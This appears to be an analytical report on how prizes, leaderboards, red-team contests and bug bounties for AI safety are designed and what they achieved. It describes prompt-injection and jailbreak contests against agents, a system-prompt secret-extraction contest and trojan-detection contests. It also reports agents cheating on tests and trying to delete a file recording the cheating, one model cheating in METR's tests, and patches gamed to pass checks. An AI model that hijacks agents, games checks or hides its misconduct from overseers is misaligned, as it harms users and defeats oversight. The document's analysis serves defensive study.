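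Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder in 2015 to limit this kind of leakage. The leaderboard reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by more than a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a step of five points, the random sheets would very probably never change the displayed score, so the entrant could not tell which were worth keeping. But the board also hides small, real improvements. If SWE-bench Verified had required each new record to be a full point higher, it would have hidden at least seven of the 13 increases in 2025 until later gains added up to a point.

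The Ladder works by withholding feedback. This does little against a developer that trains for the general type of task, because its score on hidden questions genuinely improves. A sponsor has to choose questions varied enough that the only good way to prepare for them is to improve the model.

Limits on submissions reduce the advantage of trying many times. Singh and colleagues suggest that each developer should test at most three versions at once and that the site should publish every score permanently. In the earlier example, the best of three equally good versions would score about 5 points too high on average, compared with 13 for the best of 27. Publishing every score would also show readers how many versions a developer tried. But developers may test less if every failure will be public, and so miss faults they would otherwise have found. A safety sponsor could allow unlimited private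 practice on one set of questions and a single public attempt on another.

Hays and colleagues suggest correcting the scores when a developer submits several copies of the same model, since each copy gives it another chance of a high score by luck. In their scheme, You-Rank-We-Rank, the developer must also rank its own models. Whenever the votes contradict that ranking, the models concerned all receive the lowest of their scores.

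Suppose a developer submits two identical copies of a model and ranks copy 1 above copy 2. If copy 1 scores 1,210 and copy 2 scores 1,190, they keep their scores. If copy 1 scores 1,190 and copy 2 scores 1,210, both receive 1,190. Either way, the developer's best score is the one copy 1 earned, so submitting copy 2 can't raise it. This only works if the developer commits to the ranking before it knows the votes, because otherwise it could rank the luckier copy first.

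The correction creates a new incentive for developers to misreport which of their models is best. The model a developer ranks first always keeps its own score, while a lower-ranked one may lose points. Suppose a developer has an expensive flagship and a cheap model of nearly equal quality, and cares most about winning the ranking of cheap models. If it honestly ranks the flagship first, a lucky result for the cheap model will not count in full. It may therefore rank the cheap model first and accept a somewhat lower score for the flagship. The temptation is weaker when the flagship is much better, because the false ranking would lower its score by a lot.

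Hays and colleagues identify conditions under which developers do best by being truthful, and in their simulations the scheme makes rankings more accurate even when developers get the order of their models wrong. However, they assume that developers release every model they submit, so the scheme does not deal with private tests whose results a developer can withdraw. A leaderboard would also need Singh and colleagues' ban on withdrawals.

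A simpler fix is to show a tie whenever the test cannot distinguish between two models. Haghtalab and colleagues say that Arena already does this when the models' uncertainty ranges overlap, but Hays and colleagues, writing the same year, say that Arena does not allow ties. Ties have the same advantages and drawbacks as broad grading bands.

### Tests that reject correct work

None of these repairs helps if the test marks correct answers wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that checks programs by running automatic tests on them. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4 percent of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

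That is about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct program that differed from the expected one, a model that solved all 500 tasks could score as low as 83.6 percent. The leading models in Xu and colleagues' comparison scored 79.2 percent, so much of the remaining room for improvement could have come from guessing which behaviour the tests required.

OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers the original solution can pass a flawed test by reproducing the details it requires, while a model that works out its own correct solution fails. As a result, developers that carefully remove test problems from their training data lose places on the leaderboard to those that don't.

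A flawed safety test could also reward developers for making their models less helpful. If it counts any mention of a dangerous chemical as a failure, for example, a model will lose points for warning a user not to mix two cleaning products. Auditing a sample of the answers marked as failures would catch many such errors before the sponsor paid a prize. The best models' failures are especially worth checking, since a strong model is more likely to have been right when the test marked it wrong. But an audit limited to failures would miss dangerous answers that the test passed.

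### Rankings of safety

Safety rankings vary in how much weight they give to a company's statements and to its model's behaviour. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index partly rewards disclosure. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent on their answers to prompts in twelve hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret.

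A company that wants a better AILuminate grade has to change how its chatbot responds, which is closer to the effort a safety sponsor wants. But a set of prompts tests only what a chatbot says in reply. An agent that refuses every hazardous prompt might still delete a customer's files while doing an ordinary task.

A safety test may also reward general capability rather than safety work. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues found that models' scores on many safety benchmarks rose with their general capability. For instance, a larger model may know more facts and so score better on a test of truthfulness, even if its developer did nothing to make it more honest. The researchers used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress in safety.

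Suppose that, across many models, each extra point of capability goes with 0.7 points on a truthfulness test. If a developer's new model gains 20 points in capability and 14 in truthfulness, its capability accounts for the whole improvement in truthfulness. A sponsor that paid for the 14 points would be paying for work that commercial competition already rewards. It could instead pay only for gains beyond what capability predicts. A developer might then deliberately underperform on the capability test, so the sponsor would need a capability score that the developer had other reasons to maximise, such as one that customers use.

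The adjustment also serves a different purpose from helping users choose a model. Users care whether a model tells the truth, whatever the reason, but a sponsor also needs to know the reason to decide whether its prize has drawn extra safety work, so one ranking can't serve both well.

In more recent results, capability and safety do not always rise together. GPT-5.6 Sol was highly capable but cheated unusually often in METR's tests, while its successor, Astra, was more capable and misbehaved less on replayed coding work. Tests of how agents behave under temptation may be less prone to safetywashing than tests of knowledge, though two models are too few to establish this.

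Developers that have changed their practice to rise in a safety ranking are much harder to find. None of the studies described here documents one that trained, delayed or withdrew a model for that purpose. Meta tested 27 versions of a model on Arena in a month, whereas several companies in the Future of Life Institute's index did not answer its survey. Some companies may have made improvements because of the index without saying so, but a high place on Arena clearly matters more to them.

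Researchers could use the method that Raman and colleagues applied to Arena to test whether companies respond to the index. They could check whether companies improve most on the indicators where they trail their rivals, and whether they improve faster on an indicator once the index begins to grade it. If companies caught up mainly on disclosure while their models' behaviour stayed the same, the index would mainly be getting them to produce paperwork. With only nine companies and two editions a year, collecting enough results to tell would take several years.

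## The record of red-team contests and bounties

One of the first large red-team contests took place in 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* lists the contest's tasks, such as getting a model to make a false statement about someone based on a stereotype. Roughly 2,500 people took part, according to Stormrae (2026), a company that runs its own contests. The next year, Gray Swan's first contest drew 631 people, who attacked 25 models for $40,000 in prizes (Gray Swan, 2024).

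### The Agent Red-Teaming Challenge

The contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025 was much larger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave in 44 scenarios. In one, a shopping assistant that knew its user was 14 was not supposed to buy a gun. The contestants succeeded more than 60,000 times, and every model failed repeatedly on every behaviour tested. An automated judge ruled on each submission immediately, and contestants could appeal to the institute's experts.

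The organisers called each success a "break". Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* divides the $171,800 purse into five parts:

| Prize | Total | How contestants won it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked totals | $86,000 | By making the most breaks in a weekly wave or overall |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | In proportion to their breaks |
| First breaks | $25,800 | $300 for the first person to break a model on every behaviour in a wave |
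| Over-refusals | $10,000 | $500 for each of the 20 people who reported the most |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | $100 for each of the first 50 new users to succeed |

The ranking counted only one break per person for each pairing of a model and a behaviour, so contestants who found an easy target had to move on to harder ones to keep scoring. This seems to have drawn more attempts to the more resistant models. By Gray Swan's figures, the three most resistant models each received between 98,000 and 119,000 conversations, compared with 57,000 to 76,000 for the three least resistant. Contestants needed about 68 conversations per break against the most resistant model and 15 against the least resistant.

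The best contestants nearly ran out of breaks to find. The top five each finished with 924 breaks out of 968 possible pairings, and two of the models were added late. Speed broke the tie and so decided who received $2,000 and who received $1,000. The ranking also gave no credit for finding a second way to produce the same failure, although a developer trying to fix it would want to know both.

The shared pools gave people outside the top ranks a reason to continue. Each pool resembled a Tullock contest, except that contestants received a share of the money rather than a chance of winning it all. A $15,000 pool would pay $5 per break if there were 3,000 breaks, and $1 if there were 15,000.

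The first-break prizes drew effort towards the hardest behaviours. If a wave had nine behaviours, a contestant who had broken a model on eight of them still needed the ninth to win the $300. The newcomer prize brought in people who had little chance of ranking highly. Gray Swan paid only people who had earned at least $100, and the newcomer prize alone met that minimum.

A red-team contest favours models that refuse almost everything unless it also offers a prize for finding over-refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests. Gray Swan's prize required each contestant's over-refusals to be meaningfully different from one another, which stopped people from submitting the same complaint about 22 models. But the published ranking of models counted only successful attacks, so the prize gave developers examples of excessive caution without lowering the rank of excessively cautious models.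 To lower their rank, a sponsor would also have to test every model on the same harmless requests and count the results in the ranking.

Gray Swan paid 161 people, and the top ten received 31 percent of the money. The fourth-ranked contestant earned the most, $9,262, because the other prizes outweighed the small differences between ranks. If each attempt took a minute, the prize money averaged less than $6 an hour. Many contestants evidently had motives besides money. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes a security engineer who began attacking models for fun and earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year. Gray Swan also offered the top ten fast-tracked job interviews.

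### The prompt injection contest

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that attackers in the 2025 contest had a success rate of 27.1 percent with prompt injections and 5.7 percent with messages typed directly to the agent. Late that year, Gray Swan held a three-week contest devoted to prompt injections, sponsored by the UK institute and several developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people competed for $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

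In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. For example, an agent that sorts email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Software checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

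More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31, which was not statistically significant. With 13 models, a correlation would need to be stronger than about 0.55 to reach the usual significance threshold, so a moderate link remains possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85 percent on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 percent against Kimi. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), likewise concludes that vulnerability differed sharply between models and did not vary uniformly with capability.

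Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones did resist attacks better. But in the earlier contest, attackers succeeded slightly more often against GPT-4.5 than against GPT-4o, a much smaller model from the same developer. Dziemian and colleagues think that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. If so, a ranking based on red-team results is less vulnerable to safetywashing than a test of truthfulness, because a developer has to do specific work to improve its place.

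Anthropic's models did best, and Anthropic had proposed the contest and commented on its design. That is a reason for caution about the results, but Gray Swan hosted the contest and gave the models different random names for each contestant.

Afterwards, the participating developers received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, and the UK and US institutes received everything. CAISI planned to use the data to improve its own security tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists five more rounds between early 2026 and August. Each round uses new scenarios and models, which makes it harder for a developer to do well by training on the previous round's attacks.

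### The Misalignment Bounty

In the two Gray Swan contests, the organisers specified each failure in advance. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, instead asked the public for examples of agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Palisade received 295 submissions in August and September 2025. Nine won awards totalling $3,750, with one receiving $1,000, three $500 and five $250.

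The judges used eight criteria. The misbehaviour had to cause real harm or an ethical violation, be plausible, fall within the abilities of current or near-future AI, and arise without a contrived prompt. The example also had to be new, interesting enough for people to share, threatening in a way that non-experts would understand, and explainable in two or three sentences.

In the winning example, an agent had to solve a puzzle by moving disks between stacks, working out every move itself. It broke the rules by writing a program to generate the moves. When the puzzle software detected the cheating and recorded it in a file, the agent tried to delete the file.

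Each entrant supplied a prompt and a sealed software environment in which Palisade could run an agent. A language model then searched the records of these runs for genuine misalignment, and people reviewed the examples and chose the most compelling. Despite its name, the contest was more like a tournament than a bounty, since a valid example could lose to a better one.

Only 3 percent of submissions won, but that figure doesn't measure how often agents misbehave or how many submissions were valid. A submission could lose because the agent behaved well, because the prompt pushed it into misbehaving, or because the failure was real but uninteresting. A sponsor that wanted to learn about failures would do better to publish the number of submissions that lost for each reason and pay something for valid but uninteresting cases.

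Whether an agent's misbehavior is spontaneous is especially hard to judge because entrants can rewrite a prompt until the agent misbehaves. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge this and say they did not test variations themselves. In one of the $500 winning entries, a second agent persuaded the first to release it, but the entrant had scripted everything the second agent said. The entry is evidence of how the first agent responds to manipulation, but hardly any evidence of what it does unprompted.

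Palisade published the submissions so that others could test them. It aimed to raise awareness of AI risks, so the bounty could succeed even if no developer fixed anything.

### Developers' own bounties

A developer that runs its own bounty decides which failures count and who learns about them. OpenAI's confidential biological bounty, for example, pays only for universal jailbreaks.

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for its agents. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that the program covers ways to hijack an agent but excludes jailbreaks. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, puts the top reward at $100,000, though accounts of the maximum differ. It also reports that a problem must be reproducible at least 50 percent of the time to qualify.

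A reproduction threshold saves the company from investigating accidents that nobody can repeat, but it also excludes attacks that would worry a customer. An attack that works one time in ten falls below a 50 percent threshold, yet an attacker who can try it 20 times has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A sponsor could accept less reliable attacks if the finder showed how often they worked over, say, 200 trials, and could pay less for those that succeeded less often.

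Several developers can also fund a bounty together. Reflection's report describes a three-week bounty, run by Gray Swan and co-sponsored by Reflection and other developers, for prompt injections against agents in the software that customers use. Testing agents in that software measures their safety more accurately than testing the model alone, because the software can prevent an attack or make one possible.

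### What each payment rule over-produces

Paying for every finding encourages easy variations on one discovery. In the prompt injection contest, one participant submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks, covering 21 scenarios and nine models. Under the rules of the earlier contest, one template that worked for all nine behaviours in a wave on all 22 models would have counted as 198 breaks.

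Developers benefit from knowing that a template works widely, but a sponsor can test this by computer instead of relying on people. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks this way against up to 15 models. A sponsor could therefore pay once for a new template and run such tests itself.

With a flat price, a sponsor also pays as much for a weak attack as for a powerful one. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A sponsor could reward rarity by setting aside $100 for each pairing of a model and a behaviour and splitting it among everyone who succeeds. The only person to break a resistant model would receive $100, while a hundred people who broke a weak one would receive $1 each. With 968 pairings, the sponsor would pay at most $96,800.

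Paying only the first finder avoids paying twice for the same flaw, but contestants may still duplicate each other's work. If ten people each spend 20 hours looking for a flaw with a $300 bounty, they spend 200 hours in total and nine go unpaid. People who expect to be slow may not start, and those who do have a reason to submit as soon as the attack works, before they understand why it works.

The first-finder rule discourages hoarding, since anyone who waits may lose the reward, but other rules can make waiting profitable. OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal biological jailbreak, so a person who had found one earlier and kept it secret could have earned more. In a series of contests, someone who discovers a powerful attack near the end of one round might save it for the next. Organisers can't tell from contest data how often this happens, because they see only what people submit.

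Ranking contestants by total breaks rewards volume, and speed when there is a tie. It also gives contestants a reason to hide their methods from one another. Gray Swan prohibited contestants from sharing breaks until 30 days after its 2025 contest, which prevented copying but meant contestants had to rediscover the same weaknesses. The contest produced about 64 breaks on average for each pairing of model and behaviour.

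Small changes to ranking rules can alter what contestants do. The *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile network operators' association GSMA, breaks ties in favour of the person with the higher share of successful submissions. This discourages careless guesses but may also discourage experiments. A challenge on Huntr, a platform for finding flaws in AI systems, ranks people by how short their winning prompt is. This may produce elegant attacks, but shorter attacks are not necessarily more harmful.

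Paying more for more severe failures directs effort towards the ones that matter most, provided the sponsor can assess severity independently. Otherwise, finders exaggerate. LWN, a free-software news site, quotes Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used open-source data-transfer program curl, as saying that the hope of a large reward is why every report is "labeled critical". With AI models, the sponsor and the finder can also reasonably disagree about severity. A leaked medical record may seem minor if it belongs to a test account, but serious if the same method would reveal a real patient's record.

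Some sponsors let judges reward whatever they find most interesting. At DEF CON in 2025, Gray Swan offered four prizes of $250 on this basis, partly so that the fastest person would not automatically win. This approach suits a search for ideas that nobody could specify beforehand. But it encourages contestants to look for a good story, as Palisade's criteria did, and provides little evidence of how often the failure would occur.

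### When a report costs almost nothing to write

The effort of entering a contest filters submissions, because people who doubt their own finding may not think it worth writing up. Language models weaken this filter by producing plausible reports in seconds.

Suppose a bounty pays $1,000 for a valid report, and preparing one takes $500 of work. Submitting a report is worthwhile only if it has at least a 50 percent chance of being valid. If AI cuts the cost of preparing it to $1, a one in 1,000 chance is enough. A sponsor that spends $50 checking each report could then spend $50,000 to find a single valid one.

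This is roughly what happened to curl. Stenberg first asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He tried banning offenders, but they could return the next day with new accounts. He then tried shaming them publicly, which helped only a little. He ended the bounty in January 2026 because he was getting too many worthless reports.

AI also helped people find real faults. *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a blog post quoting the Swedish news site etn.se, reports that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. A sponsor that successfully banned AI would lose such reports too. Removing the reward is less selective than checking quality, but it gives people less reason to submit guesses in the hope of making money, and those who care about the software can still report what they find.

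A refundable deposit could restore some of the cost of entry. If each finder in the example pays $50 and gets it back only for a valid report, a report that costs $1 to produce is worth sending only if its chance of being valid exceeds about one in 21. Forfeited deposits would also pay for checking bad reports. However, a deposit may deter students or people who do not trust the sponsor to judge fairly. TopCoder imposed a similar penalty for failed challenges, but in points rather than money.

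Automatic checking helps more when the sponsor can specify the failure. A computer can easily test whether an agent sent a file to the wrong person, so large numbers of bad submissions do little harm. Palisade likewise uses sealed environments and a language model to screen submissions, but people still have to spend time on the final judgment. Bad submissions do the most harm when the sponsor needs an expert to decide whether a finding is real, as is often the case with unfamiliar failures.

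Gray Swan banned automation in its 2025 contest, so contestants had to write and submit every attack by hand. The ban meant that each entry took effort and that people didn't have to compete with machines. But the sponsor learned only how well the models resisted human attackers, and real attackers can automate their attacks.

### Whether findings lead to fixes

Developers use the results of red-team contests. Forbes reports that 11 documents describing the safety of leading models mention Gray Swan, which runs such contests. But developers may use the results only to measure weaknesses, not to fix them.

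The clearest evidence that red teaming leads to repairs comes from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trains to find prompt injections (Help Net Security, *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test*, 2026). Training rewards GPT-Red for causing failures and rewards the models it attacks for resisting and completing their original task. OpenAI has trained each release since GPT-5.3 on the attacks GPT-Red finds. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI reports no change in over-refusals, so the improvement apparently did not come from refusing more requests.

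OpenAI used as much compute for this safety work as for some of its largest post-training runs, but nothing in the account suggests that a contest or prize persuaded it to do so. The contest's visible contribution was the set of scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues had published, since OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an internal copy of them.

One family of attacks suggests that finding a weakness is not enough to get it fixed. These attacks were among the most common in the 2025 contest, and OpenAI, as a sponsor, received the complete data. An early version of GPT-Red later used what appears to be the same approach to fool GPT-5.1, a model released after the contest, more than 95 percent of the time. The rate fell below 10 percent only with GPT-5.6 Sol, after training against GPT-Red. GPT-Red's version was probably stronger than the contest attacks, so OpenAI may already have fixed those, but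 any such fixes did not cover the underlying weakness.

Dziemian and colleagues tested their collection of successful attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not part of the contest. The attacks succeeded 16 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. This comparison does not show that the contest caused the improvement, because Google may have worked on defenses against prompt injection for reasons unrelated to the contest, or some other change in training may have helped.

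A sponsor could learn more by giving developers a random half of the attacks and keeping the rest secret. Suppose attacks in both halves succeed 50 percent of the time on the old model, but on the next model the shared attacks succeed 10 percent of the time and the secret ones 40 percent. The developer would have used the findings mainly to block those particular attacks. If both rates fell to 10 percent, the model would be more broadly resistant, but the sponsor could not tell whether the shared attacks had helped. Withholding attacks would leave known weaknesses unreported for a few months, so a sponsor should use this test only where the possible harm is small.

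Contest data can also benefit people other than the sponsoring developers. In 2025, Gray Swan told contestants that it did not train its own defences on their attacks. Forbes later reported that the company uses data from its contests to train Shade, an automated attacker, and Cygnal, a filter that blocks harmful answers. Gray Swan may have changed its policy between contests. A filter trained this way could make customers' systems safer even if the developers never changed their models, but contestants should know in advance who will profit from their work.

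### What a low success rate means

Success rates depend heavily on what the organisers count. For the 2025 contest, Gray Swan divided breaks by conversations and reported rates between 1.47 and 6.49 percent for individual models. The later paper uses a different count and gives an average of 12.7 percent for the same contest. Neither rate measures the effect of repeated attempts. When researchers tested a selection of the contest's best attacks, one attempt produced a violation for 20 to 60 percent of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100 percent for most models.

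The rate also depends on how hard people try. In a contest that Stormrae announced in March 2026, 14,959 people attacked one agent that controlled a pot of cryptocurrency. They sent 64,526 messages, of which five succeeded, or about one in 13,000, compared with one in 200 attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 in the prompt injection contest. But Stormrae's participants bought credits to take part and sent about four messages each, whereas Gray Swan's averaged 585 attempts each. The tasks differed too, so the much lower rate is very weak evidence that Stormrae's agent was safer.

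Contest results also depend on the attackers' skill, so even generous rules do not produce an upper bound on vulnerability if a better attacker is available. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single injection, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to cause. But OpenAI reports that on its copy of the contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human attackers.

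A model that resists nearly all attacks from one source may fail against another. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had trained against GPT-Red, failed on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8 percent of "stronger" prompt injections still succeeded.

In the prompt injection contest, contestants kept breaking each model at a roughly constant rate. Breaks should have become rarer if contestants were running out of weaknesses to find. Their reuse of attacks that had already worked may partly explain the steady rate, but the pattern gives no reason to think that they had found most of the weaknesses. Attacks succeeded least often against Opus 4.5, and contestants still broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

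A contest can also make a product look less safe than it is. Dziemian and colleagues asked developers to turn off the separate filters that some normally use to block attacks, and switched off most models' extended reasoning to make the comparison fairer. A customer might therefore face less danger than the attack success rate suggests. Comparing models under the same conditions is more informative than the rate itself, though the result could change if one developer's filters were much better than another's.

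A sponsor that wants to know how safe a product is could instead measure how much work it takes to break. It could give skilled people and automated attackers a fixed budget, leave all the usual defences on, and record how long each took to cause a first serious failure. If the best attackers needed two hours for last year's product and 200 for this year's, the developer would have made those failures much harder to cause. The test would still not measure failures the sponsor had not thought to include, or harm a model causes when nobody is attacking it.

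## The record of prizes for defences, benchmarks and research ideas

A repair, a benchmark or an idea for training a model is usually harder to judge than an attack. Prizes for such work differ greatly in how well the judges could check the entries they rewarded.

### Repairing planted flaws

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025, a contest for AI systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. The systems worked on ordinary software rather than AI models, but the contest shows how a sponsor can check repairs as well as discoveries.

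DARPA's *AIxCC* lists total prize money of $29.5 million, paid in stages. DARPA first gave seven small businesses $1 million each to develop their systems (DARPA, 2024). After a semifinal in August 2024, it announced $2 million for each of the top seven teams (DARPA, 2024). For the final, it offered $8.5 million to the top three (DARPA, 2025). About 71 percent of the money therefore did not depend on the result of the final.

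The organisers copied real software projects and planted 63 flaws in them, most of them newly written so that no AI model could have seen them in training. They knew where these flaws were, so they could count what the contestants missed, which the organisers of a red-team contest cannot do. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the scoring:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
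| A repair that keeps the software working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether an automated warning is real | 0.5 to 1 |
| A report linking several findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

The weights reflected how much of a software developer's time each submission would save or waste. A repair earned three times as much as proof that a flaw existed. For the first three kinds of submission, points fell over time, so a last-minute entry earned half as much as an immediate one.

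A team also lost points for inaccuracy. If half of its submissions on a project were correct, it lost 6 percent of its points there, and if only 40 percent were correct, it lost 13 percent. Both figures fit a deduction of (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of submissions that were correct. If a team with five correct repairs worth 6 points each added five wrong guesses, its score would fall only from 30 to 28.1. By this formula, adding five guesses would raise its expected score if each had better than about a one in 20 chance of being right. Such a lenient rule is workable when computers do most of the checking, but it would not have helped the maintainer of curl.

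Even so, the penalty decided second place. Theori, a team of AI researchers and security professionals, lost 16.3 points because fewer than a third of its repairs were accurate. Without the penalty, it would have beaten the security company Trail of Bits, which finished 8.7 points ahead and won $1.5 million more in prize money.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent). (DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number.) In the semifinal, teams found 37 percent and repaired 25 percent. The two rounds are not strictly comparable, because in the semifinal a team had to prove a flaw existed before it could earn points for repairing it. The organisers dropped that rule because it held back teams that were better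 at repairing flaws than at finding them.

### What the winning score measured

Team Atlanta, a group from several universities and Samsung Research, scored 392.8 points, almost 80 percent more than Trail of Bits, and won $4 million. Zhang and colleagues, who include members of three finalist teams and the organising company, attribute most of the gap to reliability. The second- and third-placed systems largely stopped scoring partway through the final, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another team lost most of its repair points because of a software bug.

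Many of the planted flaws weren't especially difficult. Zhang and colleagues later tried standard methods on all 63. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of varied inputs until one makes it fail, found 34, and a simple AI repair agent fixed 31. They estimate that a system that reliably applied such methods would have finished in the top three. Rewarding reliability suits a sponsor that wants software able to run unattended for days, but the ranking is weak evidence of which team had the best research ideas. In DARPA's podcast *AIxCC* (2025), programme manager Andrew Carney says the scoreboard accurately reflects how the teams performed in the contest, but not what their systems can do.

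Judges know where a planted flaw is, but not whether a repair is right. The organisers tested each repair against the triggering inputs that all the teams had found, which is stricter than using only a team's own. But Zhang and colleagues also had experts read repairs that had passed every automated check. Of the repairs from two general AI methods, 38 percent from one and 46 percent from the other were wrong. Some stopped an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions, without correcting the error that caused it. The two highest-scoring finalists did better, but about a fifth of their repairs were still wrong.

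The problem persists with newer models. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two leading models from 2026 on six complex flaws. The models seldom repaired a flaw completely without changing the program's other behaviour, and they sometimes added code that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Six hard cases are too few to establish a general error rate, but they suggest that a sponsor paying for repairs should budget for expert reviewers, at least for entries that might win.

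The finalists also found flaws that nobody had planted, though the number is uncertain. DARPA reported 18, and Zhang and colleagues reported 25. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that engineers reproduced 27 issues, but the affected projects don't regard some of them as security problems. Nobody knows how many unplanted flaws the systems missed.

### After the prize

Teams had to release their systems as open source to receive their money. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues) reports that more than half a year later, all seven systems remained largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. The winning system needed more than 20 rented cloud machines and was tied to an environment that the organisers had shut down. The researchers were promoting their own framework as a remedy, but they had examined the code of every finalist.

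DARPA anticipated some of this and added $1.4 million for teams that apply their systems to critical infrastructure. It pays in steps of $10,000, up to $200,000 per team, which is more like a bounty than a tournament.

Woeste reports that FuzzingBrain, which came fourth, has since found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and that maintainers have repaired 36 of the flaws. These repairs are better evidence of the contest's value than the final scores. But general-purpose AI models also became much better at finding flaws after the contest, so some of this work might have happened without it.

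DARPA also advertises an average cost of $152 per successful task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the finalists spent $359,000 on computing and AI models during the final. The $152 covers running a finished system but leaves out two years of development and the $29.5 million in prizes, which matter more to a sponsor deciding whether to hold such a contest.

### Builders against breakers

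An organiser that does not know how a defence might fail can pay rival teams to find out. Researchers at the University of Maryland did this in Build It, Break It, Fix It, a programming contest they ran three times in 2015 with 116 teams. Teams first wrote a program to a specification and earned points for correctness and speed. Other teams then looked for faults and submitted tests to prove them. In the last round, the builders repaired their programs. If one repair resolved several reports, the organisers counted those reports as a single fault.

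This kind of scoring makes it harder for a defence to do well by preparing only for a fixed list of attacks, because breakers can study each defence and adapt. It also gives breakers a reason to look carefully, which Bova and colleagues' auditors often lacked. The sponsor doesn't need to list the weaknesses in advance, as long as it can recognise a successful attack.

A contest for defences needs to balance the rewards for defending with the penalties for side effects. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) describes DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016), in which automated systems attacked one another's programs and defended their own. One competitor claimed to have simulated an entry that did nothing and found that it would have placed third. Repairs could slow a program down or take it out of service for a round, and both lost the team points.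 A team could therefore do well by leaving its programs' flaws unrepaired and hoping that nobody attacked them.

A language-model version took place at the 2024 SaTML conference on machine-learning security. Defenders used extra instructions and filters to stop a chatbot from revealing a secret written in its instructions, and attackers then tried to extract it. The organisers required defended chatbots to remain useful, since a chatbot that never answers would keep any secret. Attackers broke every defence at least once, and the organisers published more than 137,000 of the conversations.

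Rankings in such a contest depend partly on where attackers spend their time. Suppose each attempt against either of two defences has a one in 5,000 chance of success. A defence that faces 10,000 attempts has an 86 percent chance of breaking at least once, while one that faces 1,000 has an 18 percent chance. Assigning attackers at random would make the comparison fairer but would stop specialists from choosing the defences they understand best.

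Amazon held a larger successor in 2025, the Nova AI Challenge, with ten university teams. Five built AI coding assistants meant to resist misuse, and five built automated attackers. Each team received $250,000 in sponsorship before competing, and the best team on each side won another $250,000. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future cyber challenge could similarly let systems attack their rivals' repairs, which might expose incorrect repairs that pass ordinary tests.

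Breakers can expose only the failures that count under the rules. In the SaTML contest, a defence that kept the secret but gave users dangerous medical advice would not have been penalised unless the usefulness test happened to detect that advice.

### Hidden triggers in models

In a trojan-detection contest, organisers train a model to misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger, and contestants try to find the trigger or identify the tampered model. The Center for AI Safety helped run such contests at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022 and 2023.

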